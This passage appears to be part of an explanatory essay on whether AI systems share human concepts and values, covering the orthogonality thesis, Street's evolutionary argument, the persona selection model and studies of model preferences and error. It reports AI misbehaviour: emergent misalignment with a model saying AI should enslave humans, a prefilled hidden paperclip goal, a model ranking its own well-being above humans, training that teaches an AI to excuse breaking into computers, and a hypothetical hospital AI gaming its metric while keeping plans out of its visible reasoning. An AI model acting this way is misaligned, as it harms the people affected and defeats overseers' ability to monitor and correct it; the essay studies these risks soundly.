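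The method cannot determine whether anything outside the J-space is unfamiliar. It describes activity as a list of words from the model's vocabulary, so a concept with no word would appear as a misleading mixture of words or not at all. In its basic form, it also misses ordinary concepts that take more than one vocabulary item to write. Anthropic expects the lens to capture the workspace only approximately. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on a model whose internals are public, so those findings are less likely to be peculiar to Claude.

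### Whether agreement between models includes us

Similarity between independently trained networks is not enough to show that they are converging on the way the world is, and so on concepts that people have too. Suppose two networks and a person each list the ten pictures most like a given one, and six pictures are on both networks' lists. The person's list could contain the other four pictures from each network's list and two that neither network chose. The networks would then agree with each other more than either agreed with the person, and none of the six pictures they agreed on would be on her list.

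Networks can learn the same concepts for reasons that have little to do with the world, because most have similar designs and learn by similar methods from overlapping data. For example, nearly all photographs on the internet have been compressed, which leaves faint traces in them. Networks trained on those photographs could all learn to distinguish kinds of trace that no person notices. They would then share a concept that people lack, but it would be about file formats rather than anything in the scenes.

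Shared compression traces can't explain why a network that sees photographs agrees with one that reads only captions, because captions contain no such traces. But people chose what to include in both the photographs and the captions, so the networks may agree partly because they learned from human choices. That possibility makes their agreement weaker evidence that any mind would divide the world in the same way, but better evidence that these networks divide it somewhat as people do.

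According to a related proposal, which Pierucci and colleagues call the Universal Representation Hypothesis, features shared by independently trained networks are especially likely to match human brain responses, while features found in only one network need not. If this is right, two networks should rarely share only features that are foreign to us. But the hypothesis describes a tendency, and Pierucci and colleagues argue that two systems could converge on a distinction that has no adequate human description.

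Concepts that people don't share may become more common as AI systems learn from one another. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites cases in which artificial agents, trained to cooperate by exchanging signals, communicated almost perfectly in codes that people could barely interpret. In other work, agents that began with human language drifted away from it when their reward depended only on success at a task. An unfamiliar code can still express familiar concepts, but the agents had reason to keep any distinction that helped their partners, whether or not people also made it.

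## Whether shared reasoning brings shared values

Two minds could share concepts, agree about the evidence and plan by the same methods, and still want different things. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves, scores the positions they lead to and picks the move with the best score. If a programmer puts a minus sign in front of the scores, the program will play to lose, with the same knowledge of the rules and the same search method.

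Suppose both versions of the program also predict the opponent's moves. If a program expects a rook to move and the opponent moves a bishop, the board shows that the prediction was wrong. But no position on the board can show that the second program's goal of losing is mistaken. The asymmetry argument extends this difference to minds in general. A learner can correct false beliefs when its predictions fail, but no observation shows that a final goal is mistaken. Minds that learn from the same world could therefore come to agree about the facts and still have different goals.

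### What the world corrects

In item 21 of the list that MIRI published, Yudkowsky applies this argument to training. A bad goal can produce rewarded behavior in every case developers test and quite different behavior elsewhere, so training may never correct it. In item 22, he adds that intelligence has a relatively simple core, which works because the world is orderly, but that good values have no such core for training to find. He concludes that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behavior will.

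His evidence is human evolution. For a very long time, natural selection strictly favored whatever left more descendants. It produced brains good enough at physics to reach the Moon, but people did not come to want as many descendants as possible, and they invented and used contraception.

Training examples can leave false beliefs uncorrected too. The image networks that relied on texture, for example, learned a rule about cats that failed on new pictures. Developers can also correct some bad goals, since they can penalize an assistant for flattering a customer as they can for getting a sum wrong. The difference between beliefs and goals is clearest after training. An AI with a false belief about bridges may notice its mistake when a bridge falls down, but nothing will correct a bad goal unless a person notices it, objects and still has the power to change it.

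Some final goals do depend on beliefs that evidence can correct. A villager who wants above all to please the spirit of a lake may learn that the lake has no spirit. She then knows that her goal rests on a false belief, but she can't infer from this what to want instead.

### Bees, lions and bonobos

Charles Darwin made a similar point about animals in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He thought a social animal could develop an intellect equal to ours without acquiring our moral sense. Various animals have some sense of beauty but admire very different things, and he thought their sense of right and wrong could vary in the same way. If people grew up in exactly the conditions of hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers". The religious writer Frances Power Cobbe rebuked him for treating the bees' brutality as moral, according to the Darwin Correspondence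 Project.

Darwin's example doesn't clearly involve different final goals. Worker bees get rid of males when the hive can't feed them. A woman with ordinary human values might reluctantly kill in a famine if she thought that everyone would otherwise starve. Her final goals would differ from ours only if she still thought the killing right when there was plenty of food.

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, uses cases that are harder to explain by circumstances. In one, people evolved to be more like lions, so men often feel that the situation calls for killing children who are not their own, and women do not hold it against them. In another, people evolved to be more like social insects and see their own survival as good only when it is useful to the community. Street argues that our considered moral judgments would also have been different in such cases,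 in ways that loosely matched these feelings. Her cases do not require the lion-like people to be worse than us at physics or planning.

Street connects these cases to the asymmetry between beliefs and values. Any explanation of why it helped our ancestors to believe in cliffs and predators has to mention the real cliffs and predators that could kill them. But to explain why they valued their children, we need only say that parents who did so left more descendants, whether or not children really are valuable. So natural selection gives us a reason to trust our ancestors' beliefs about cliffs, but no such reason to trust their values.

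People can reflect on their values and reject some of them. Street accepts that this has changed human morality a great deal. But she argues that reflection always judges some values by others, so it has to start from values a person already holds. In a footnote, she imagines an alien investigator whose values are entirely different from ours but who reaches the same conclusion as Street about the nature of value, for the same reasons. If such an investigator is possible, two minds could agree about moral philosophy and still disagree about what to do.

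### What intelligence allows

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, distinguishes a weak and a strong version of Bostrom's thesis that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. The weak version is that a capable agent could have any goal that an agent could work out how to pursue. The strong version adds that the agent would need no special defect or twist in its thinking to have such a goal.

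Arbital supports the strong version with a thought experiment. Suppose aliens offered us a fortune for every paperclip we made. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make many. We would ask how many paperclips each plan would produce and which plans would produce more, and both are questions of fact. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could ask the same questions, so wanting paperclips wouldn't make it any less capable than us.

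Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a restricted version of the thesis, with exceptions much like Bostrom's. One of his arguments concerns an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. If people could build one, they could connect it to an ordinary AI with any goal they liked. The AI would ask the oracle what each action would lead to, and take the one that best served its goal. Together they would be a superintelligent agent with that goal. Anyone who thinks that superintelligence must bring good values has to explain why such an oracle is impossible, or why nobody could use it this way.

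Armstrong also quotes a commentator who asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. The question is a little unfair, because a chess program has no concept of hunger, and people who expect values to converge usually mean minds that can understand reasons for action. The oracle argument is stronger, because an oracle could understand everything people say about hunger.

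Armstrong accepts that the thesis is only about which minds are possible. He expects developers to aim for a narrow range of goals, and thinks the thesis is useful to them mainly as a warning that intelligence alone will not guarantee good goals.

### If reason can discover moral truths

The opposing view compares moral discovery to mathematical discovery. Because people can reason in general ways, they can discover truths that never helped their ancestors survive or reproduce, such as the fact that there is no largest prime number. If there are moral truths, for example that agony is bad whoever suffers it, a capable mind might discover those too, whatever its origins.

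In correspondence with Street, Parfit suggested that natural selection may have favored our ancestors for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favored cheetahs for their speed. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer developed a related argument in 2012. Selection easily explains why people care about their children and allies. It doesn't so easily explain why some people conclude that a stranger's welfare matters as much as their own, since acting on that belief would usually help other people's genes. They think reason explains this belief better. If they are right, other reasoning minds might well discover it too.

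Street replies to Parfit that his account is worse science than hers because it adds moral truths that the explanation doesn't need. She answers the analogy with other subjects by arguing that scientists start with mostly accurate beliefs, whereas moral reflection starts with values that selection favored for reasons other than accuracy. That seems right about concern for one's family. It is less convincing about impartial concern for strangers, although people could have reached that by extending sympathy that first evolved within families.

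Other philosophers think that moral realism, the view that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks of them, survives Street's argument. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts all fail. Knut Olav Skarsaune's *Darwin and moral realism* argues that realists have a good answer to Street whether a certain claim about value is true or false, so evolution adds nothing to the doubts about moral knowledge that realists already faced.

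Even a successful defense of this kind may not help someone who expects AI to share our values. Suppose that pleasure really is good and pain is bad, and that natural selection happened to make animals seek one and avoid the other. Humans would then have some correct values because of how they evolved. An AI with a different origin would not have those values unless it could discover the same truths by reasoning alone.

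A common objection to Street, described in the Harvard philosophy course handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), is that her argument proves too much. If evolution undermines the idea that our reasons for action are independent of our attitudes, it should also undermine that idea about our reasons for belief, a conclusion many philosophers find absurd. Street accepted this conclusion in *Evolution and the Normativity of Epistemic Reasons*. It makes little difference to forecasts of what a mind will do.

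### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

An AI that discovered a moral truth would come to share our values only if the discovery also changed what it wanted. The argument that shared reasoning brings shared values therefore needs a premise that Arbital calls "universalist moral internalism", which holds that knowing what is right must motivate any being that understands it. Many philosophers accept a weaker view, that a person who sincerely calls an act right is at least somewhat motivated to do it. That view doesn't imply that an agent indifferent to morality would be motivated by someone else's moral judgments.

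Suppose an AI wants only paperclips and can predict perfectly which acts people will call cruel, and why. A defender of the premise could say that it doesn't truly understand cruelty, since anyone who did would want to avoid it. This may be a reasonable use of "understand", but it doesn't help us predict what the AI will do. Without such understanding, the AI could still predict people's reactions, hide its plans and build a factory. Arbital makes the same reply to philosophers who refuse to call such a machine intelligent or rational.

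The premise could still matter if a mind can't be very capable unless it takes some reasons seriously for their own sake, and if a mind that does so will eventually apply the same standard to other people's interests. The paperclip maker would then be less capable than it seems, and would fail at some task that did not involve morality. Defenders of this prediction would have to say which task. Most adults can explain why theft is wrong, and those who steal anyway are not noticeably worse at tasks unrelated to morality, such as arithmetic.

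The orthogonality thesis is also compatible with the existence of moral truths. It may be a fact that people matter and paperclips don't, and an AI may know this and not be motivated by it. Arbital points out that we couldn't learn whether people matter by watching the AI make paperclips.

### Duties that come with being an agent

A second kind of argument tries to derive moral duties from something that every agent already wants. The best-known modern version is in Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978), and Armstrong cites work by András Kornai that applies it to AI. Gewirth's reasoning goes roughly as follows:

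1. An agent acts for some purpose, and so regards that purpose as good.
2. It can't achieve any purpose without some freedom and well-being.
3. It must therefore regard its freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. It must therefore claim a right to them, since it cannot accept that others may take them away.
5. Its reason for claiming this right is only that it is an agent with purposes.
6. It must therefore accept that every other agent with purposes has the same right.

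If the argument works, even an agent that cares only about paperclips would contradict itself by harming people. The argument doesn't depend on the agent having moral feelings, and its first two steps resemble Bostrom's argument that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to survive and acquire resources.

The fourth step is the weak one. An agent can regard its own freedom as necessary and resist anyone who threatens that freedom without claiming that they are wronging the agent. A burglar who needs darkness, for example, may do everything he can to keep the street lamp off without thinking that the householder owes him darkness. Because the agent doesn't have to claim a right for itself, it isn't committed to granting one to anyone else.

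Gewirth's defenders have answers to this, but a practical problem would remain even if every step were valid. The argument shows at most that an agent that ignores others' rights is inconsistent. As with circular preferences, an agent has a practical reason to fix the inconsistency only if it harms the agent. A powerful AI might accept the proof, admit the contradiction and lose nothing by carrying on as before.

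### Learning values from human writing

An AI might come to share human values simply because it learned to think by studying what people wrote. In a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Quintin Pope listed many objections to Yudkowsky's arguments. He argued that training data shape a mind far more than its architecture does. He concluded that the minds training can actually produce vary much less than all possible minds do, and that those trained on human data will be more like us than Yudkowsky expects.

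Pope also rejected the comparison with evolution. Natural selection could not reward or punish each thing a person did. It shaped the brain's learning rules and basic rewards, and people then acquired most of their particular values during their lives. For example, people like ice cream because they have eaten it and enjoyed it. Developers can respond directly to what a model does, so Pope thinks training is more like a person's upbringing than like the evolution of the species.

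This is a good objection to treating evolution as a close guide to training, but it doesn't show that a model will adopt the values it reads about. To predict what people write, a model has to learn how both saints and swindlers think, and it can't adopt all of their values at once. A novelist can likewise understand murderers well enough to write a convincing one without wanting to kill anyone.

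In a series of essays from 2022, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed a model of the human brain in which reasoning and values have separate sources. One part of the brain, which includes the cortex, learns nearly everything from scratch using general methods. Another part, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate drives such as hunger, pain and the desire for company. These drives determine what counts as success for the first part. If engineers copied the first part and wrote their own version of the second, they could build a machine that learned and planned much as people do but had motives no person has ever had.

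Byrnes's division is partly speculative, because neuroscientists disagree about how much of the cortex's organization is innate. But his argument requires only the weaker claim that the same learning method could work with different drives. That is plausible, since people with similar intelligence differ greatly in how much they enjoy company or mind other people's pain. This claim also helps explain why Pope's comparison with upbringing may fail. A child learns kindness from her parents partly because she already cares what they think of her, and an AI might have no equivalent drive.

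In essays from 2025, Byrnes distinguished language models from the brain-like AI that worries him most. A language model learns to predict what a person would write next and then writes it, so its predictions about people directly become its own behavior. Human brains don't work this way. For example, someone who expects a colleague to shout doesn't start shouting. Byrnes thinks this imitation accounts for much of the good behavior of today's models, and that systems that learn mainly by pursuing rewards would lack this advantage. He and Pope therefore disagree less about today's language models than about how developers will build more capable systems.

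### The assistant as a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe in more detail how human values could enter a language model. All three work at Anthropic and draw partly on their experience with its Claude models. In the first stage of training, a language model learns to continue all kinds of documents. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, it has to represent what each knows and wants. It learns to simulate a vast number of such characters, or personas. In the second stage, developers reward good answers in conversations between a user and an assistant. According to the persona selection model, this mostly refines one character, called the Assistant, whose traits explain most of the behavior users see.

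On this view, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is, so training a model to give a certain answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it. This could explain a result that Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which it wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them to the user. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20 percent of the time. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

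Someone who secretly sabotages a customer's software is more likely than most people to be malicious in other ways. This may explain why a model trained to write insecure code can also express a wish to enslave humanity, though the two have little in common. The best evidence for this explanation is that the effect disappears when the user in the training examples asks for insecure code. The code is nearly the same, but writing it on request doesn't suggest bad character. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising her for playing a bully in the school play.

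Studies of models' internal activity support the same view. In a version of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment, researchers found a pattern of activity that they could change to strongly increase or reduce the bad behavior. The pattern also appeared when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Another group found a direction in several models' internal activity that represents how much like an assistant the current character is. This direction existed before the second stage of training, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues warn that such studies may exaggerate the continuity, because representations learned from human text may be easier to recognize than those developed later.

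If the persona selection model is right, an AI's values will usually fall within the human range, but they need not be good. Ordinary writing includes tyrants, liars and stories about murderous machines. In one test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning for it with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model went on to write that the goal was to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that anything in the second stage of training encouraged this goal. The model probably learned this apparently alien goal from what people have written about dangerous AI.

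The persona selection model also treats values and reasoning differently. Language models have made mistakes that few educated adults would make, such as saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues suggest that the underlying network portrays a knowledgeable assistant but isn't capable enough to do it properly. Similarly, a novelist who believes that water boils at 50°C will give that mistake to a brilliant scientist in her book. If they are right, the Assistant's intentions would be human even though the system's reasoning sometimes wasn't. This explanation is plausible for odd arithmetic mistakes, but it makes the theory harder to test, because its defenders could attribute almost any inhuman behavior to a poor portrayal of the Assistant.

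### What might be behind the character

The main rival to this picture is named after the shoggoth, a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. A popular cartoon shows the language model as this monster, wearing a small smiling mask that represents the friendly assistant. On this view, the model has goals of its own and plays the assistant only because that serves them. Marks and colleagues compare this view with several others.

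| View | What has goals | Whether understanding the Assistant is enough to predict the system |
|---|---|---|
| Shoggoth | The underlying network, whose goals may be alien | No, because the network can drop the character |
| Router | The characters, plus a simple mechanism that chooses between them | Not always, because the choice of character can serve a goal that no character has |
| Actor | Another human-like character who plays the Assistant | Only if the actor always stays faithful to the part |
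| Operating system | Only the characters that the network simulates | Yes, apart from errors in the simulation |

On the router view, a system could deceive people even if none of its characters is dishonest. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge extends to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to answer well in general but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate Alice for most questions and Bob for questions about the Olympics. Bob would truthfully say he knew nothing about them, but the system as a whole would be hiding what it knows.

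When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem without the usual conversation format, it treated the request as text from a computer file and continued the file. In such cases, the model seems to have no more of an agenda than it had after the first stage of training. This is evidence against a strong shoggoth, because if the friendly assistant were only a mask, we might expect other goals to appear outside conversations.

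Another experiment counts against the opposite extreme. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the model will have to solve a simple dice problem, and if it lands tails, it will have to help poison a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 versions, which also varied which side of the coin went with which task, the model systematically favored the result that led to the task it preferred. Before the second stage of training, the underlying network usually gave the two results about equal chances.

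The Assistant's preferences evidently affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. The network may have acquired those preferences, as the shoggoth view suggests. It may instead have learned to tell stories in which things go well for the Assistant, or the other characters may have picked up the Assistant's traits. In any of these cases, not wanting to help poison a city is an ordinary human preference.

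Marks and colleagues say the evidence doesn't settle which view is right. They note that training can produce goal-directed behavior without human characters, as it did in AlphaZero. They think the second stage of training probably reuses the characters from the first, since that is the simplest way to produce a good assistant. Much longer training, or training on tasks unlike anything people do, could change this. They had not noticed the persona selection model becoming less accurate during 2025, when developers greatly expanded the second stage, but they consider it plausible that it will.

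### Measuring what models prefer

Another way to study an AI's values is to ask it to choose between many pairs of outcomes. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues described 500 outcomes in short sentences, and asked language models which of two they would prefer. They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders. They then fitted a model in which each outcome *A* has an average utility μ(*A*) and a spread σ(*A*), which represents how much the answers vary:

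probability of choosing *A* over *B* = Φ( (μ(*A*) − μ(*B*)) ÷ √(σ(*A*)² + σ(*B*)²) )

Here Φ turns a difference into a probability. A difference of zero gives one half, and a large difference gives nearly 1. If a language model's answers were random or circular, no set of utilities would fit them well.

The more capable models gave more consistent answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of the preferences the researchers checked were circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The preferences of capable models were also more similar to one another. Some of these preferences were disturbing. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

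The models learned from much of the same text and went through similar training, which could produce similar preferences without any help from reasoning. Their convergence is therefore weaker evidence that better reasoning leads to shared values than it first appears. They also converged partly on preferences that most people would reject on reflection, which someone who expects reason to discover moral truths would not predict.

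The exchange rates are easy to misread because a moderate tendency in a model's answers can produce an extreme ratio. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives. Suppose it rises by one point for each tenfold increase, every spread is 1, and a model's utility for saving Japanese people is always one point higher than for saving the same number of Americans. The formula implies that the model will choose the Japanese group about 76 percent of the time when the numbers are equal, yet the same one-point lead makes one Japanese life worth ten American lives.

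Critics have also questioned how stable the preferences are. In 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models' answers to survey questions about values often changed with the format of the question. They also found that GPT-4o, when asked to choose between lives in different countries, often gave a neutral answer if allowed to, which shows that forcing a choice can create an apparent preference. Mazeika and colleagues had presented the options in both orders, so that a model that always picked the first would count as indifferent. This removes the effect of order, but not of wording or a missing neutral option.

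*Utility Engineering* is good evidence that large models' answers to one kind of question have a consistent structure. It's much weaker evidence about their final goals, because a model may not act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest in a survey. People's survey answers are also an unreliable guide to what they do.

### Training that bends good intentions

Pachocki describes two main approaches to giving an AI good values. In the first, developers reward good behavior while they train the model to achieve goals. This works well on average, but it depends on the training covering enough situations. The second relies on what the model learned from human text, and he gives the persona selection model as an example. He warns that training on very hard objectives can distort a model's well-meaning thoughts, which is an objection to relying on the second approach.

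Suppose an AI has to find a certain file and accepts that it must not break into private computers. It finds the file on a computer with a very weak password. It might reason that a computer so poorly protected is effectively public, and take the file. If nobody checks the reasoning and training rewards success, training will reinforce that argument. After many such cases, the AI may still say that it respects privacy, and perhaps in some sense still mean it, but the principle will no longer stop it from breaking into private computers.

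Pachocki says that this likely happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model. He gives no details, so the claim is hard to assess, but it fits what other researchers know about training, which strengthens whatever leads to reward. His account also suggests checking for the problem by monitoring what models write while they reason. OpenAI does this, and it tries not to reward or penalize that writing, so that its models have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions. But Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning.

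This kind of failure makes values and reasoning harder to separate. The AI may still hold ordinary human principles. But if training continues long enough, the excuses could become an automatic part of how the AI classifies computers as public or private. The bad argument for an exception would then have become a new concept, which would change what the old principle means.

### When one claim is evidence for the other

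The arguments about moral truth and rational agency give little reason to think that good reasoning produces human values. The two may still occur together because they have a common cause. Portuguese speakers, for example, are more likely than other people to cook with salt cod, though Portuguese grammar has no effect on cooking. Someone who already knew where a person grew up would learn much less about their cooking from their language.

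Training could connect reasoning and values in the same way. Suppose that half of all advanced AI systems learn mostly by imitating people and the other half learn mostly by trial and error. The probabilities below are invented to show how the inference works.

| How the system learned | Probability of human-like reasoning | Probability of human-like values |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 90% | 80% |
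| Trial and error | 30% | 10% |

Suppose also that, within each group, systems with human-like reasoning are no more likely than the rest to have human-like values. If we know nothing about a system, the chance that it has human-like values is 45 percent. If we learn that it reasons as people do, the chance rises to about 63 percent, because it probably learned by imitation. If we instead learn that its reasoning is alien, the chance falls to about 19 percent. Likewise, learning that a system has alien values lowers the chance that it reasons as people do from 60 percent to about 41 percent.

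If we already know how a system learned, its reasoning gives no further evidence about its values. This is roughly our situation with today's language models. We know they learned from human text, so seeing one think aloud like a sensible person adds little evidence. The amount and objectives of its later training are more informative.

In real systems, reasoning and values would not be fully independent even within a group, because goals contain concepts. Alien concepts of people and welfare are therefore some evidence that an AI's values are alien too. Human-like concepts are weaker evidence that its values are human, and an odd way of adding numbers is no evidence about its values.

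## What each claim implies for predicting AI behavior

A forecaster who is wrong about an AI's values will misjudge its goals, while one who is wrong about its reasoning may know its goals but still misjudge how it will pursue them. How much either mistake affects a prediction depends on the method used, because every method assumes something about the AI's mind.

### Methods of prediction

The most natural way to predict an agent's behavior is to imagine oneself in its place. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road brakes for the child who may run after it, without needing a theory of children. This method works when the other mind wants similar things and thinks in similar ways. Bostrom illustrates how it fails with an example from Yudkowsky. Old science fiction magazines showed insect-like monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists had given the monsters their own tastes,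 although a creature with its own evolutionary history would have no reason to find a woman attractive. Bostrom notes that people also misjudge intelligence, as when they attribute a mind to simple chat programs such as ELIZA, from the 1960s.

Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as a rational agent, assumes less. We have to know the agent's goals and trust that it is good at achieving them, but it doesn't have to want what we want or think as we do. Dennett also described a design stance, in which we predict what a thing will do from what it is for. We don't need to open up an alarm clock to expect it to ring at the time we set. In his physical stance, we work from the laws of physics, which nobody could do in practice for a computer running an AI.

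To use the intentional stance on an AI, we need to know something about its goals. Two of Bostrom's three routes to predicting what a superintelligence will want are design and inheritance. If developers can reliably build in the goal they choose, someone who knows their intentions can predict the AI's goal before it exists. Developers can't yet do this reliably with language models, which they produce through training. Inheritance could help because an emulation of a human brain might keep that person's motives. A language model inherits from millions of writers instead of one brain, and the persona selection model is a theory about which parts of that inheritance end up guiding it.

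Bostrom's remaining way to predict an AI's behavior is from convergent instrumental reasons, which requires hardly any knowledge of its final goals. He thinks this method is more useful for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to recognize what would help them. Critics of instrumental convergence dispute how much anyone can predict this way.

A forecaster can also extrapolate from an AI's past behavior, whatever its goals and reasoning. Whether either claim is true matters little to this method while the AI does familiar work. But extrapolation helps little once conditions change, as with the Danish car tax, and it fails if the AI behaves differently when it believes people are testing it.

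### Predicting the result without the moves

People can sometimes predict a good deal about an agent that thinks better than they do. Yudkowsky made this point in essays from 2008, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had remarked on how hard it is to write about a character much more intelligent than the author. A club chess player who faces the world champion can't predict the champion's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the champion, but she can be almost certain that she will lose.

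The rating system that chess federations use makes this kind of forecast precise. It counts a win as 1 and a draw as one half, and predicts a player's average result from *d*, the number of rating points by which she leads her opponent:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d* ÷ 400))

A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The formula contains nothing about moves.

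The prediction that the stronger chess player will win assumes that both players are trying to win. A chess program that plays to lose would lose more reliably with a better search. If we are wrong about an agent's goal, its skill makes our forecast of the outcome worse.

Knowing how an agent reasons helps us predict its actions, but only once we have some idea of its goals. A chess player who has studied the same opening books as her opponent can often guess his next move if he is trying to win. If she didn't know what he wanted, she could work out what he would do for each of several goals and see which goal matched his moves. People often infer strangers' goals this way. They have to assume that the stranger reasons in a familiar way, because otherwise they couldn't tell strange goals from strange reasoning by behavior alone.

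An agent with alien values can be predictable if its goals are known. Wanting only to count the sand on Boracay is as alien as any goal in this debate, but anyone who knew an agent had this goal could predict that it would go to the beach, keep careful records and object to people carrying sand away. Human goals can be harder to guess, such as what a colleague would want as a present. But people who don't know an agent's goals tend to assume human ones, so they are likely to mispredict an agent with alien values.

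Chess is also an unusually safe setting for predicting a result without predicting the steps that lead to it. The rules limit the champion to legal moves, and sacrificing a bishop harms nobody outside the game. In most other work, people also care about the steps, because the steps cause the side effects.

### An AI told to shorten hospital waits

Suppose a hospital tells an AI to cut its patients' average waiting time. Three patients arrive at nine in the morning, when only one doctor is on duty. One has chest pain and needs an hour with the doctor. The other two have minor cuts and need ten minutes each.

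| Order of treatment | Wait for the patient with chest pain | Waits for the patients with cuts | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain first | 0 minutes | 60 and 70 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Cuts first | 20 minutes | 0 and 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

Taken literally, the instruction favors treating the cuts first, but any nurse would see the patient with chest pain first because she knows the hospital's unwritten priorities.

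An AI with human values and human-like reasoning would understand the instruction as the nurse does. It would look for delays that help nobody, such as blood samples that sit in a tray until a porter comes. The hospital's managers could predict most of this by imagining what a good colleague would do. The extent of its knowledge might surprise them, or it might surprise them by making the kind of mistake managers also make. Its stated reasoning would help them about as much as a colleague's memo. But even a well-meaning system can describe its own methods wrongly, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it explained how it added two numbers.

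If the AI had human values but alien reasoning, the managers could still predict the result, but not the steps. The AI would shorten waits without sacrificing seriously ill patients. It might move the knee clinic from Tuesday to Thursday and change the order in which the pharmacy fills its shelves, and children would then be seen sooner without the managers understanding why. Its errors would be surprising too. It might judge urgency by a pattern that had matched the nurses' judgment in every past record, then send home a man any nurse would have kept. Its explanations in English might only approximate its real reasoning, or be correct but far too long to check. The managers would learn more by trying each change on one ward first and letting nurses overrule the AI.

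Suppose the AI has alien values and human-like reasoning, and wants a low average for its own sake. Even a cynical manager wants one only to get a bonus or a quiet life. But anyone who knew the AI's goal could predict its steps by imagining a manager who would do anything to lower the average. The AI would treat patients with cuts first, steer very sick people to other hospitals and start the clock late. In the 2000s, some English hospitals reportedly kept patients outside in ambulances because the clock for a four-hour target started only when they came in.

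The managers would be surprised only if they had assumed that the AI cared about patients. They might have assumed this after months in which it could lower the figure only by helping patients. Reading the AI's reasoning could help most in this case, because the plan would be in familiar terms. But an AI that thinks like a person can also see why it should not write such a plan down.

If an AI's values and reasoning were both alien, managers who didn't know its goal could predict very little. They might guess that it would want to keep its access to the booking system and collect more data, since both would help with many goals. They could also fail to notice a harmful step after the AI had taken it. Suppose the AI rewords the appointment letters in a way that looks harmless, and the average falls because people who read English poorly stop coming. Even a clear and friendly explanation of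 the new wording wouldn't reveal what the AI wanted or how it had chosen the words. The managers would do better to restrict what the AI can change and to measure things the instruction left out, such as deaths and the number of patients who never arrive.

### Systematic and random errors

All four versions of the hospital's AI pursue something consistently. An AI could also fail by doing different things on different occasions, for no purpose at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is of this kind. They ran each model on the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

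error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. Error-incoherence is the researchers' term for the share of the model's error that comes from variance. Suppose three systems each estimate a patient's wait three times, and the true wait is 30 minutes.

| Estimates in minutes | Bias² | Variance | Share of the error from variance |
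|---|---|---|---|
| 38, 40, 42 | 100 | 2.7 | 3% |
| 10, 30, 50 | 0 | 267 | 100% |
| 29, 30, 31 | 0 | 0.7 | 100% |

Someone who knew the first system's error could subtract ten minutes and rely on the result. No such correction would make the second system reliable, even though it is right on average.

The study covered models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The models repaired software and answered questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula that compares probabilities instead of distances.

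Across all the tasks and leading models in the study, the longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Hard questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were much less consistent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. When the researchers repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 a question about disconnecting it, the answer changed nearly every time.

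The results for model size were less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions they were somewhat less consistent, though Hägele and colleagues call that trend noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small networks to imitate a procedure that finds the lowest point of a curved surface step by step. The larger ones reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target before they learned to move toward it consistently.

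When a task can be repeated, averaging the answers reduces random error but not bias. With 32 attempts, the variance falls to about one thirty-second of that of a single attempt. An AI that acts in the world often can't do this, because actions such as discharging a patient from a hospital can't be repeated and averaged.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, its failures will probably resemble industrial accidents rather than serve a stable goal. But their tests had clear right answers, so the goal that training rewarded was close to the one people intended. Where the two goals differ, as with "cut the average waiting time," the researchers worry that systematic error would come to dominate, because a more capable model comes closer to achieving the goal it was actually given.

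### Disputes about the study

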